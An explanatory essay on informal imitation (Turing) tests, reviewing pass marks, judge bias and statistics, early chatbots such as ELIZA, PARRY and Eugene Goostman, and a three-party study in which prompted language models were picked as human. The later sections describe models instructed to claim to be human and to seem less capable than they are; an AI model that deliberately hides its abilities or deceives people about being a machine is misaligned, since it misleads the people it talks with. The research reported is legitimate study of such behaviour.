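# Whether Passing an Informal Imitation Test Indicates Capability or Social Impact

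## What is an imitation test, and what counts as passing?

In an imitation test, a person converses by text and must say whether the partner is a human or a machine. It is better known as the Turing test, after the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950. For decades it mainly interested philosophers, who argued over whether a machine that passed would be thinking, and programmers, who entered chatbots in contests. Interest widened with language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce more of it. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, reported the first pass in a controlled experiment that kept Turing's setup of one interrogator, one human and one machine. How much a pass means depends on the rules, which have varied a good deal since 1950.

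### Turing's game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions came from ordinary usage, a Gallup poll could settle the question, which Turing thought absurd. He proposed asking instead how a machine would do in a game.

Turing's imitation game starts with a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits apart from the other two, knows them only as X and Y, and asks questions to work out which is which. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but if she writes that she is the woman, the man can write the same. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator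 would decide wrongly as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?"

The test is conducted in text because Turing did not want to mark a machine down for lacking human skin. The interrogator can ask about almost any subject, and the paper's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness (the human or machine under judgment) waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. So even in the original design, the best answer is the one a person would give, whether or not it is correct.

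Turing's paper is unclear about whom the machine should imitate. When it restates the question some pages later, a man replaces the woman. Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, has counted seven different imitation games in the text, according to a Communications of the ACM report on a meeting for the paper's 75th anniversary. Some commentators hold that the machine must pose as a woman. The Turing scholar Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of the paper, thought this unlikely, since Turing elsewhere described the machine as pretending to be a man. In Copeland's reading, the man-woman game instead supplies the error rate against which to score the machine. Most modern tests omit that game and have a human and a machine both claim to be human.

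Copeland also corrected the common belief that Turing meant the test to define thinking. Turing offered it as a criterion. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it failed the game, so failure proves little. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, he said he did not want to define thinking, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

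### Two forecasts, and a pass mark that Turing never set

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The percentage and the time limit come from this forecast, not from his earlier description of the game.

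Turing's forecast was a guess about the state of engineering around the year 2000. He did not write that a machine which met it would have passed the test, or would be thinking. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time is still right more than twice as often as wrong, so the machine in the forecast remains fairly easy to tell from a person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) treats the figures as a prediction separate from the criterion. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same distinction, since the percentage, the minutes and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted in the test, and Turing fixed them only in his forecast. The 1952 broadcast also supports this distinction. According to Proudfoot, Turing thought then that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He may have changed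 his mind in two years, but it is easier to suppose that he had in mind a harder test than the one in the forecast.

The "30% pass mark" is 100% minus a 70% rate of correct identification. Its best-known use is in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), which announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed and gave the rule as being mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) also calls 30% misidentification Turing's criterion, and gives two stricter marks, 50% and the rate at which human witnesses were judged to be human. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) says that Turing set no strict threshold but that later readers often cite one of about 67–70% correct identifications.

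Anyone can adopt 30% as the passing mark by convention. A machine that reaches it has done what Turing expected of machines by 2000, which is of some historical interest, but it has not become indistinguishable from a person.

Confirming Turing's forecast takes more than a few fooled judges. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is a mathematical average over many judges rather than a particular person. Turing's text supports this reading, since he imagined using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. The test also needs many games. If a machine passes for human in 10 of 30 games, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 19% to 51%. That result is consistent with both a machine that falls well short of Turing's forecast and one that judges cannot tell from a person.

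Turing made a second, less quoted forecast in the same paragraph: by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast is about society, so checking it would mean studying how people talk, rather than running games and counting verdicts as one does for the first. Either forecast could come true without the other. People might speak freely of thinking machines while every machine still failed the game, or a machine might play perfectly and most people still refuse to say that it thinks. Turing did not argue that the first development would bring about the second.

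### One witness or two

In a three-party test, the interrogator questions a human and a machine and decides which is the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions a single witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing's 1950 paper describes both. Its game has three parties, but the paper also mentions a version without the second witness, which Turing likened to an oral examination. In the 1952 radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he proposed that a jury ask the questions. Jurors would judge many times, sometimes facing a real man, and the machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of them.

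According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing saw a weakness in the jury version of the test, because jurors afraid of being embarrassed at being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. A trusting judge who calls every witness human does just as much damage, since any machine would then score 100%, even one that types gibberish.

The table shows the scores that a judge's habits produce regardless of the machine's skill, with a perfect judge included for comparison.

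| The judge | Two-party: machines called human | Two-party: people called human | Three-party: machine picked as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| calls everyone human | 100% | 100% | impossible, since only one witness can be picked |
| calls everyone a machine | 0% | 0% | impossible, for the same reason |
| tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| is always right | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the two-party test, the share of machines called human means little without the share of people called human. Machines and people are indistinguishable only if the two shares are equal, whatever their level. In one two-party experiment that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, judges took the best version of the language model GPT-4 for human in 49.7% of games. They took real people for human in 66% of games, so they could tell the two apart to some degree, even though 49.7% is close to chance. With equal numbers of people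 and machines, judges with these rates would be right about 58% of the time.

In a three-party test, the interrogator has to name exactly one witness as the human, so a general readiness to believe or doubt cannot raise or lower the machine's score. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. It equals 100% minus the interrogator's accuracy. If nothing in the two conversations helps to separate human from machine, and each witness's side of the screen is random, the win rate will settle at 50%. According to Jones and Bergen, a machine that does well in a two-party test might be easily mistaken for a human, while one that reaches 50% in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, argues that both formats are valid but have different consequences for method.

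Interrogators who are bored, or who have no idea what to ask, will also produce a win rate of 50%. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) makes the general objection that indistinguishability can reflect the limits of the observer and need not mean that human and machine work alike. A partial remedy is to include a program that any attentive judge should catch. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and interrogators picked it over the human in only 23% of games. The same people could therefore spot a weak machine in the same set-up, which rules out blind guessing throughout but leaves open whether more expert interrogators would have done better against the stronger machines.

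To show that a machine is indistinguishable from a human, a researcher has to show that there is no difference between them, and a small study will often miss a difference that exists. If the machine's win rate is well above 50%, interrogators are telling the witnesses apart but getting the labels backwards. This result doesn't fit a strict reading of "indistinguishable", but Jones and Bergen count it as a pass. They reason that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, and that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

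### What makes a test informal

An informal imitation test uses short, unstructured conversations and untrained judges, often without controls or a pass mark fixed in advance. Each of these features makes a pass easier to get or harder to interpret.

- **Length.** Five minutes of typing allows only a few exchanges. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games the median was eight messages. The five-minute limit is a convention taken from the forecast; Turing set no duration for the game itself.
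- **Lay judges.** In the 1950 paper Turing left open whether interrogators should be experts; in the 1952 radio discussion he asked for jurors who were not expert about machines. Lay judges are therefore in keeping with his design, but people without practice may not know which questions give a machine away.
- **No incentives.** A judge who gains nothing from a right answer has little reason to press hard. Wellyanto and colleagues, who tested whether friends could pick out a particular person in a chat, paid the interrogator $5 for a correct guess and the impersonator $10 for a wrong one.
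- **No weak program as a control.** Without one, nobody can tell a skilful machine from an inattentive judge.
- **No pass mark fixed in advance.** An organiser who sees the results first can choose among 30%, 50% and the human rate, and a machine may clear one and miss the others.

Some imitation tests are more informal than others. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before collecting data, assigned witnesses at random, used a control and repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. But they used lay interrogators and left rewards for accuracy to later research. Their result is much stronger evidence than a contest with a handful of judges, though it is still evidence about ordinary people in short conversations.

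### Ability, influence and thresholds

A capability is what a system can do on a defined task with the right prompting and equipment. Passing for human in a five-minute chat is a narrow capability, and we need evidence to tell whether it indicates broader ones. Social impact is a change in how people, firms or governments behave that one can trace to a system. Turing's second forecast concerns something close to this. A program with very little capability can have social impact if enough people believe in it.

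AI developers now make commitments that depend on what their systems can do. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. A capability threshold in such a policy is a level, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. It resembles a pass mark, but reaching it has practical consequences, so a developer that picks the wrong measure may act too late or restrict a harmless system.

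Past imitation tests therefore raise three questions. What does a pass show about a machine's abilities? What did passes change about how people used, trusted or regulated these systems? How much should either answer count when developers and regulators set a threshold?

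## How did programs before language models fool people, and what followed?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. It was the first program designed explicitly for interactions with humans, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) points out that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. He did not set out to fool anyone, but some users took the program for a person. For the next half-century, other programmers entered contests with variations on its methods.

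### ELIZA

ELIZA has no grammar and almost no knowledge of the world. It works from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, compared the method to a foreigner with a good ear who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". To seem sympathetic, the foreigner asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The question works whatever "unhappy" means. Weizenbaum's best-known script, DOCTOR, used this trick to play a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's statements as questions.

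The script that Weizenbaum (1966) printed as an appendix shows how the program answers "My mother takes care of me":

1. It scans the sentence from left to right and swaps the pronouns, which gives "your mother takes care of you".
2. It looks for the keyword with the highest rank. Here that is "my", which has a rank of 2.
3. It tries the first pattern listed under "my": any words, "your", any words, a word tagged as family, any words. "Mother" has the family tag, so the pattern fits. The fifth piece of the sentence is then "takes care of you".
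4. It takes the next unused template for that pattern, "who else in your family", and adds the fifth piece. The reply is "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU".

Four replies in Weizenbaum's published sample conversation come from this one list of templates, in the order the script gives them, though the exchange sounds like a therapist following up a lead. The family tag is just as mechanical. The script has it for "wife" but not for "husband", so "My husband takes care of me" would match a cruder pattern that echoes the sentence.

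If the program finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on" or returns to something it stored earlier. It does the latter at the end of the sample conversation, when the user types only "Bullies" and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there, which she had mentioned near the start. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, wrote that any continuity a reader sees before that last line is an illusion, because each reply depends only on the sentence just before it.

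Weizenbaum had his program play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum also told users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of that role. He reported that the replies quickly got worse when they did.

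In the late 1950s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a personal problem through a microphone. The answers were random, but people found advice in them anyway and often said that they had seen at a glance what the counsellor meant.

Nobody knows how many users ELIZA fooled. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no count and described no controls. He called this a striking form of Turing's test and asked what design would make it rigorous. He suggested letting subjects believe that a person was typing in another room, then gradually making the program worse until they stopped believing it.

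In the most famous story about ELIZA, Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. It may be, but a person typing about private matters might want her employer out of the room whatever she thought of the computer. The record has other weaknesses. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) reported several versions of the sample conversation in the archives, with signs that Weizenbaum tidied it for publication, and considered whether the women in his stories were composites. They later said they were fairly sure of the secretary's name.

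The ELIZA effect, named after this story, is the tendency to credit simple programs with understanding or feeling. Berry and Ciston quote two definitions from the 1990s. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it as reading far more understanding into strings of symbols than is warranted, and the sociologist Sherry Turkle described it as treating responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. Neither definition requires people to believe that the program is human, so someone who isn't fooled in an imitation test can still show the effect.

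Weizenbaum turned against such uses gradually. In 1966 he wrote that there was "a certain danger" in how easily a program could seem to have judgment. A year later he was still mild about computer therapy, saying that it was not his field and that technical problems would delay it for a very long time. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, he called most psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, "instant converts" and recalled that they kept urging him to develop the program for clinical use. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life to Publicizing the Threat Posed by A.I.* traces his later campaign against AI to this alarm.

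Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital also used a program similar to ELIZA to study two-party conversation, and Garfinkel studied ELIZA transcripts with them. Hobbyists copied DOCTOR for decades, especially after a magazine printed a BASIC version in 1977. Researchers still use ELIZA as a weak control in imitation tests.

Weizenbaum replaced the original with a second ELIZA that could calculate and remember. In one of its scripts, the user says that the radius of a ball is 10 and asks for the area. The program asks whether a ball is a circle. When the user says no, it asks whether a ball is a sphere, then gives the right answer, about 1,257. Edwin Taylor, a physics educator at MIT, used another script to quiz students on how to synchronise clocks in New York and San Francisco. Weizenbaum explained that he had changed the aim from hiding misunderstanding to revealing it. The new program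 was more useful than DOCTOR, but questions such as whether a ball is a circle would immediately show users that they were talking to a machine.

### PARRY

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, was among those who hoped to use conversational programs in therapy. His best-known program, PARRY, simulates a male patient with paranoid beliefs. Colby meant it as a scientific model, reasoning that mechanisms that produce paranoid talk might help to explain it.

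*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how the program works. It classifies each of the interviewer's remarks as malevolent, benevolent or neutral by matching known words and phrases. It tracks fear, anger and mistrust as three variables. An insult raises anger, a threat raises fear, and mistrust rises with both. Friendly or neutral remarks lower all three. The program then picks a sentence from prewritten lists according to the topic, the conversation so far and the three levels. With high anger and moderate fear, it might produce "Do you know what you are doing?" If it recognises nothing in a remark, it asks what the interviewer means, continues with the topic or changes the subject. A "strong" version expresses delusions about the Mafia, while a "weak" one only hints at suspicion.

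PARRY carries some information over from one exchange to the next, which ELIZA hardly does. Colby's group ran enough tests to determine whether this mattered to the judges.

*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports the first test. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a paranoid patient from a locked ward and PARRY by teletype, without being told that a simulation was involved. They rated how paranoid each answer was, from 0 to 9, and also rated each patient overall. The researchers then posted transcripts to 105 more psychiatrists, again without mentioning a computer, and 33 returned usable ratings. A researcher had corrected the interviewers' typing errors before they reached PARRY, but had not done so in the interviews with human patients.

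Of the 41 psychiatrists in the two groups, 15 rated PARRY as more paranoid overall than the patient, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid, and 6 rated them equal. Colby and colleagues took this as support for the simulation. But the near balance comes from combining two versions of PARRY that each differed from the patients. Eleven psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patient and 2 rated it as less, while 4 rated the weak version as more paranoid and 18 rated it as less. The result shows that Colby could adjust the program's level of paranoia, but it is weaker evidence that either version matched a real patient.

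The interviewers' recorded comments reveal more than the totals. A doctor who expects a patient will look for an illness to explain a bad answer, and will probably find one. One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY printed "No one has any power over gangsters". The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow, and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. In earlier informal trials, three clinicians had diagnosed brain damage, a mistake Colby's group traced to the program's poor understanding of what people typed.

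None of these judges had to decide whether a patient was a machine. Colby and Hilf asked that question separately, by post, of people who read one transcript of an interview with PARRY and one of an interview with a patient. They told these readers that one of the two interviewees was a computer. In 1973 they repeated the test with a version of PARRY that printed its stock sentences at random, regardless of what the interviewer had typed.

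| Who judged | What they compared | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY and a patient | 41 of 100 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY and a patient | 67 of 100 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | random PARRY and a patient | 69 of 200 | 34 (49%) |

The computer scientists picked out the machine 48% of the time, and the psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY were never asked to do so. Later accounts often combine the studies and attribute the 48% to psychiatrists who had interviewed PARRY or read its transcripts.

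Both groups in the first two rows scored close to chance, which resembles a pass in Turing's game, but the samples are small. The 95% interval for the psychiatrists runs from about 36% to 67%, so perhaps two in three could have told the difference. The readers also could not ask their own questions and relied on those of interviewers who had no reason to try to expose a program. Colby and Hilf wrote in 1972 that the judges in an ideal test would hold the interviews themselves, and that their program would fail it.

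Random PARRY, the program in the last row, ignored its interviewer entirely and did as well as PARRY, so the chance-level results cannot be evidence for PARRY's variables or its pattern matching. Colby and Hilf (1973) concluded in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* that asking which patient is the machine is too coarse a test. They also asked psychiatrists to rate the answers on particular scales. Random PARRY scored 4.9 for bizarreness, against 2.4 for the patients. Ordinary PARRY differed from the patients on seven of twelve scales. It seemed angrier (3.0 against 2.0) and less deluded (1.5 against 3.1), and it understood less of what people said to it. Colby learned from these ratings which parts to repair, which he could not have learned from a verdict of "human" or "machine".

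Colby kept improving the model, and a later version had separate parts for parsing what the interviewer typed and deciding how to respond. In 1972 researchers connected PARRY to a DOCTOR program over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the transcript became a minor classic. The main legacy was a method of validating models with blind judges, rating scales and a random control, though later contests mostly ignored the method. The National Institute of Mental Health and the Pentagon's research agency funded the work, but their funding began before the results came in, so it cannot have been a reward for passing.

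### MGonz

Colby's interviewers at least knew they were in a study. In 1989 Mark Humphrys, a student at University College Dublin, left a program called MGonz to answer messages sent to his account on an academic computer network. It used ELIZA's methods with a different personality. When it had no good match for what someone typed, it swore, accused the person of lying or asked about their sex life. A user at Drake University in Iowa argued with it for about an hour and a half.

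Abuse works well for a program with no memory because in a quarrel each retort answers only the one before, people repeat themselves, and nobody expects a fair reply to a point. The target is also too busy defending himself to wonder much about what he is talking to. Humphrys also stressed the role of surprise, since the student in Iowa had no warning that he might be talking to a machine, whereas people who entered a chatbot contest knew that some of their partners would be machines.

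This evidence about machines comes from one conversation with one person, who was not asked to judge whether MGonz was human. Humphrys later published an account titled *How My Program Passed the Turing Test* and acknowledged that the claim depends on how one defines the rules. MGonz does not seem to have led to any product or line of research.

### The Loebner Prize and A.L.I.C.E.

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, launched an annual imitation contest in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. The most human-like program each year won a small prize, originally $2,000. Loebner also offered two larger prizes that nobody ever won, $25,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a person in text and $100,000 for one that could also handle sound and pictures.

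The first contest took place in Boston in November 1991. To give the programs a chance, the organisers let each contestant choose a single topic. Joseph Weintraub entered PC Therapist under "whimsical conversation", where a reply that makes no sense can pass for a joke. Five of the ten judges took the program for human. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, a woman answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, and one of them reasoned that no human would know so much about him. Turing had expected a machine to avoid this kind of suspicion by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

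Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, made the main criticism in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), arguing that limiting the topic removed what made Turing's test demanding and that the prize rewarded tricks. He imagined a prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. People with springs on their shoes would have won, and better springs would never have led to an aeroplane. He wrote that the experience with ELIZA had already shown that "a test based on fooling people is confoundingly simple to pass".

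Loebner replied that nobody had formally tried Turing's test in the forty years since the paper, and that this alone justified the contest. He had a point about the history, since Colby and Hilf had written in 1973 that none of their tests was one of Turing's games. But Shieber's complaint was that the contest did little for research, and being the first of its kind didn't change that. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the prize a publicity stunt and jokingly offered money to anyone who could stop it.

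The organisers dropped the topic limits in 1995 and kept changing the length of the conversations, from five minutes in 2003 to more than 20 the next year, back to five in 2008 and up to 25 in 2010, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Scores also depended on who was judging. In 2011 a panel of children put Tutor joint first, while the adult panel put it last of four. In 2019, the last year of the prize, members of the public talked to programs they knew were programs.

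The Loebner Prize's clearest success is A.L.I.C.E., which won in 2000, 2001 and 2004. Its author, Richard Wallace, kept ELIZA's basic method of matching patterns to prepared replies but wrote tens of thousands of these pairs. He wrote them in AIML, a simple markup language designed for the purpose, and released the software under a free licence. Other people then used it to build their own chatbots, including Steve Worswick's Mitsuku, which won the prize five times between 2013 and 2019. A company called Pandorabots hosted AIML chatbots. The medals brought A.L.I.C.E. attention, but the free licence and a language that amateurs could learn probably did more to spread it.

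The commercial link is harder to establish for other winners. Elbot, which fooled three of twelve judges in 2008, came from Artificial Solutions, a firm whose business was already automated conversation. The prize was good publicity, but there is little evidence that it changed what the firm sold.

### Cleverbot

Rollo Carpenter, who won the Loebner Prize in 2005 and 2006, built Cleverbot to reuse what the public typed instead of writing its replies himself. The program stores what people type to it, and when a new conversation resembles an old one, it returns something that a person once typed at a similar point. Its sentences sound human because humans wrote them. Its replies also include denials of being a robot, because users often typed those.

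In September 2011 Carpenter entered a modified Cleverbot in a test at Techniche, a student festival in Guwahati, India. Thirty volunteers typed for four minutes each, half of them with Cleverbot and half with a person, while an audience watched on screens. The volunteers and the audience cast 1,334 votes, rating Cleverbot human 59.3% of the time and the people human 63.3% of the time.

This design was better than many because it included a human score. That score shows that Cleverbot's 59.3% was high partly because these voters were generous to everyone, and it leaves a gap of only four points. If the votes were independent, with about half cast on the machine and half on people, the 95% interval for that gap would run from about −1 to 9 points. But the votes were not independent, because hundreds of them concerned the same few conversations. With only about 15 conversations on each side,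 the true uncertainty is much larger. The test therefore could not establish whether Cleverbot matched a person or fell short.

Carpenter was modest about the result and said that such tests show imitation of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. Cleverbot was a popular website before the festival and remained one afterward.

### Eugene Goostman

Three programmers, Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, began developing the chatbot Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. They gave it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who had a guinea pig and whose father was a gynaecologist. Veselov explained that a boy of that age knows some things but not everything. A judge would forgive gaps in his knowledge because he was young and mistakes in his English because he was Ukrainian.

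The program had a long contest record before it became famous. At the 2008 Loebner Prize, it fooled one of twelve judges. In June 2012, it won a contest at Bletchley Park with 30 judges and a reported score of 29%. That score must be based on some number of conversations other than 30, since 8 of 30 is 27% and 9 of 30 is 30%. On 7 June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, the organisers reported a score of 33%, and Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading declared that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

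The 2014 test also had 30 judges. Each held five-minute conversations with all five competing programs and with a person alongside each program, for a total of 300 conversations. Goostman's score of 33% means that 10 of the 30 judges labelled it "human". With one fewer, it would have scored exactly 30% and missed the organisers' mark of more than 30%.

A sample of 30 cannot bear that much weight. The usual (Wilson) formula for a 95% confidence interval is

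(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 10 games in 30, the Wilson score interval with p = 1/3, n = 30 and z = 1.96 is 0.352 ± 0.160, or 19% to 51%. The 30% mark is well inside this range, so the result does not establish that Goostman's long-run rate was above 30%. A program that fools only a quarter of judges in the long run would still score 10 or more out of 30 about one time in five. Five programs competed that day, and each had a chance of a lucky score.

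It was also not clearly the first program to pass by this standard, since PC Therapist had scored 50% in 1991 and Cleverbot 59% in 2011. Warwick anticipated this objection, saying that others had used the name of the test, but that this event had more simultaneous comparisons, independent verification and no restriction on topics. The unrestricted topics do distinguish it from the 1991 contest, but they don't address the size of the sample.

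Other critics looked at the conversation itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson chatted with a version of Goostman later that month and asked how many legs a camel has. The program answered that it was something between two and four, maybe three, and gave the same answer for an ant. Asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said that it couldn't choose right now and asked where Aaronson was from. A 13-year-old from Odesa knows these things, so the program's persona doesn't explain its answers. Aaronson may not have had the contest version, but the exchange suggests that a judge with the right questions could have found similar failures in five minutes. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued more generally that an untrained judge may mistake wit for reality, and that the deflection becomes obvious to anyone who knows how such programs work.

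The announcement made headlines around the world and then drew many rebuttals. It does not seem to have led to a notable product or a new technique. Its most useful effect on research was probably to increase interest in alternatives to the test. Marcus helped to organise a workshop in January 2015 on what should replace it, and the Winograd schema challenge was among the alternatives that gained attention. In that challenge, a program must work out which noun a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it. Hector Levesque had proposed the challenge several years earlier, but Goostman gave its supporters a good example of the existing test's weaknesses.

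### How much language the tricks required

These programs shared a small stock of devices, most of which ask very little of the machine.

| Device | Examples | What the program has to do with the words |
|---|---|---|
| A role that excuses odd answers | therapist, paranoid patient, foreign teenager | Nothing, since the author chooses the role in advance |
| Returning the user's words | ELIZA | Find a keyword, swap pronouns, rearrange the pieces |
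| Deflection | MGonz's insults, Goostman's questions to the judge | At most, detect that no better rule applies |
| Reusing other people's sentences | Cleverbot | Find a similar earlier exchange |
| Short sessions | Cleverbot's four minutes, Goostman's five | Nothing, since the organisers set the limit |
| Unsuspecting partners | MGonz, PARRY's interviewers | Nothing |

PARRY comes closest to an exception because it had to distinguish threats from kind words to raise the right variable. This crude form of interpretation changed how paranoid the program seemed, but the random version shows that readers could fail to spot the machine even without it.

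The devices also substitute for one another. A short session protects a program from judges who are looking for a machine, but MGonz kept going for an hour and a half with a partner who was not looking for one. Weizenbaum suggested in 1966 that the test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, rather than whether he can keep a conversation going. A program can keep a conversation going with a therapist's questions, a paranoid's suspicions or a teenager's jokes even if it lacks basic facts, such as how many legs an ant has.

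## When do people mistake language models for humans?

Eugene Goostman's developers gave the chatbot the persona of a foreign teenager, partly to excuse its limited knowledge. Language models can instead fail an imitation test because their answers show more knowledge than most people have, are tidily written, and, without instructions, tend to disclose that they come from an AI. Researchers who want a model to pass therefore spend much of their effort instructing it to seem less capable than it is.

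### Early two-party tests

The largest early test was a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?", in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either another person or a language model playing a character. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a bot, according to Wellyanto and colleagues. The bots therefore passed for human 40% of the time, more often than Turing forecast, though his forecast was for five-minute conversations.

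Scores then rose quickly. Jones and Bergen cite a later two-party study in which judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and the newer GPT-4o 77% of the time. Both models had a persona prompt, a set of instructions to adopt a particular human character and writing style. Judges who are trusting can inflate two-party scores like these. When other researchers ran three-party tests with older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. These results didn't establish whether a newer model with a good prompt would also fail when interrogators compared it directly with a real person.

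### The three-party test

To answer that question, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who participated for course credit, and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The students played first, and Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with the workers to replicate the results. They released their findings in the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and published them in the journal PNAS in May 2026, adding a longer version of the experiment.

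Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness, in random order. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, wrote the first message in each, and had up to five minutes. Messages were limited to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not give it away. At the end, the interrogator chose which chat partner they thought was human, rated their confidence, and wrote a reason. Participants did not learn whether they had been right until the study was over, if at all.

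The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and a version of ELIZA running the DOCTOR script. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games, with these win rates:

| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
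| LLaMa-3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt as the human, over the real human, nearly three times out of four, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 78%. The interval is fairly trustworthy because each interrogator was due to talk to GPT-4.5 with this prompt only once, so a few gullible people could not have produced the result by being fooled repeatedly.

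Students did better than the online workers against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could test whether a witness knew the latest slang or where people eat lunch on campus. The model's prompt also included some local information, the psychology department's current courses. Despite their shared background, students picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in more than two thirds of games.

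### The persona prompt

Even the plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also contained the instructions given to human players, recent news that the model could not have learned in training, and details such as how much participants earned. The persona prompt added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

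That addition doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, and raised LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. So it is misleading to say that GPT-4.5 passes the test without also saying which prompt it was given.

Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They then tested the best combinations on new people, so a lucky pick cannot explain the scores. But the scores are only for the best prompt they found, and other prompts might do much worse or better.

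Jones and Bergen argue that a model still passes the test if it relies on a prompt. A person also wrote the instructions behind ELIZA's behaviour, and a developer could train the same style into a model so that it needed no prompt. However, Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

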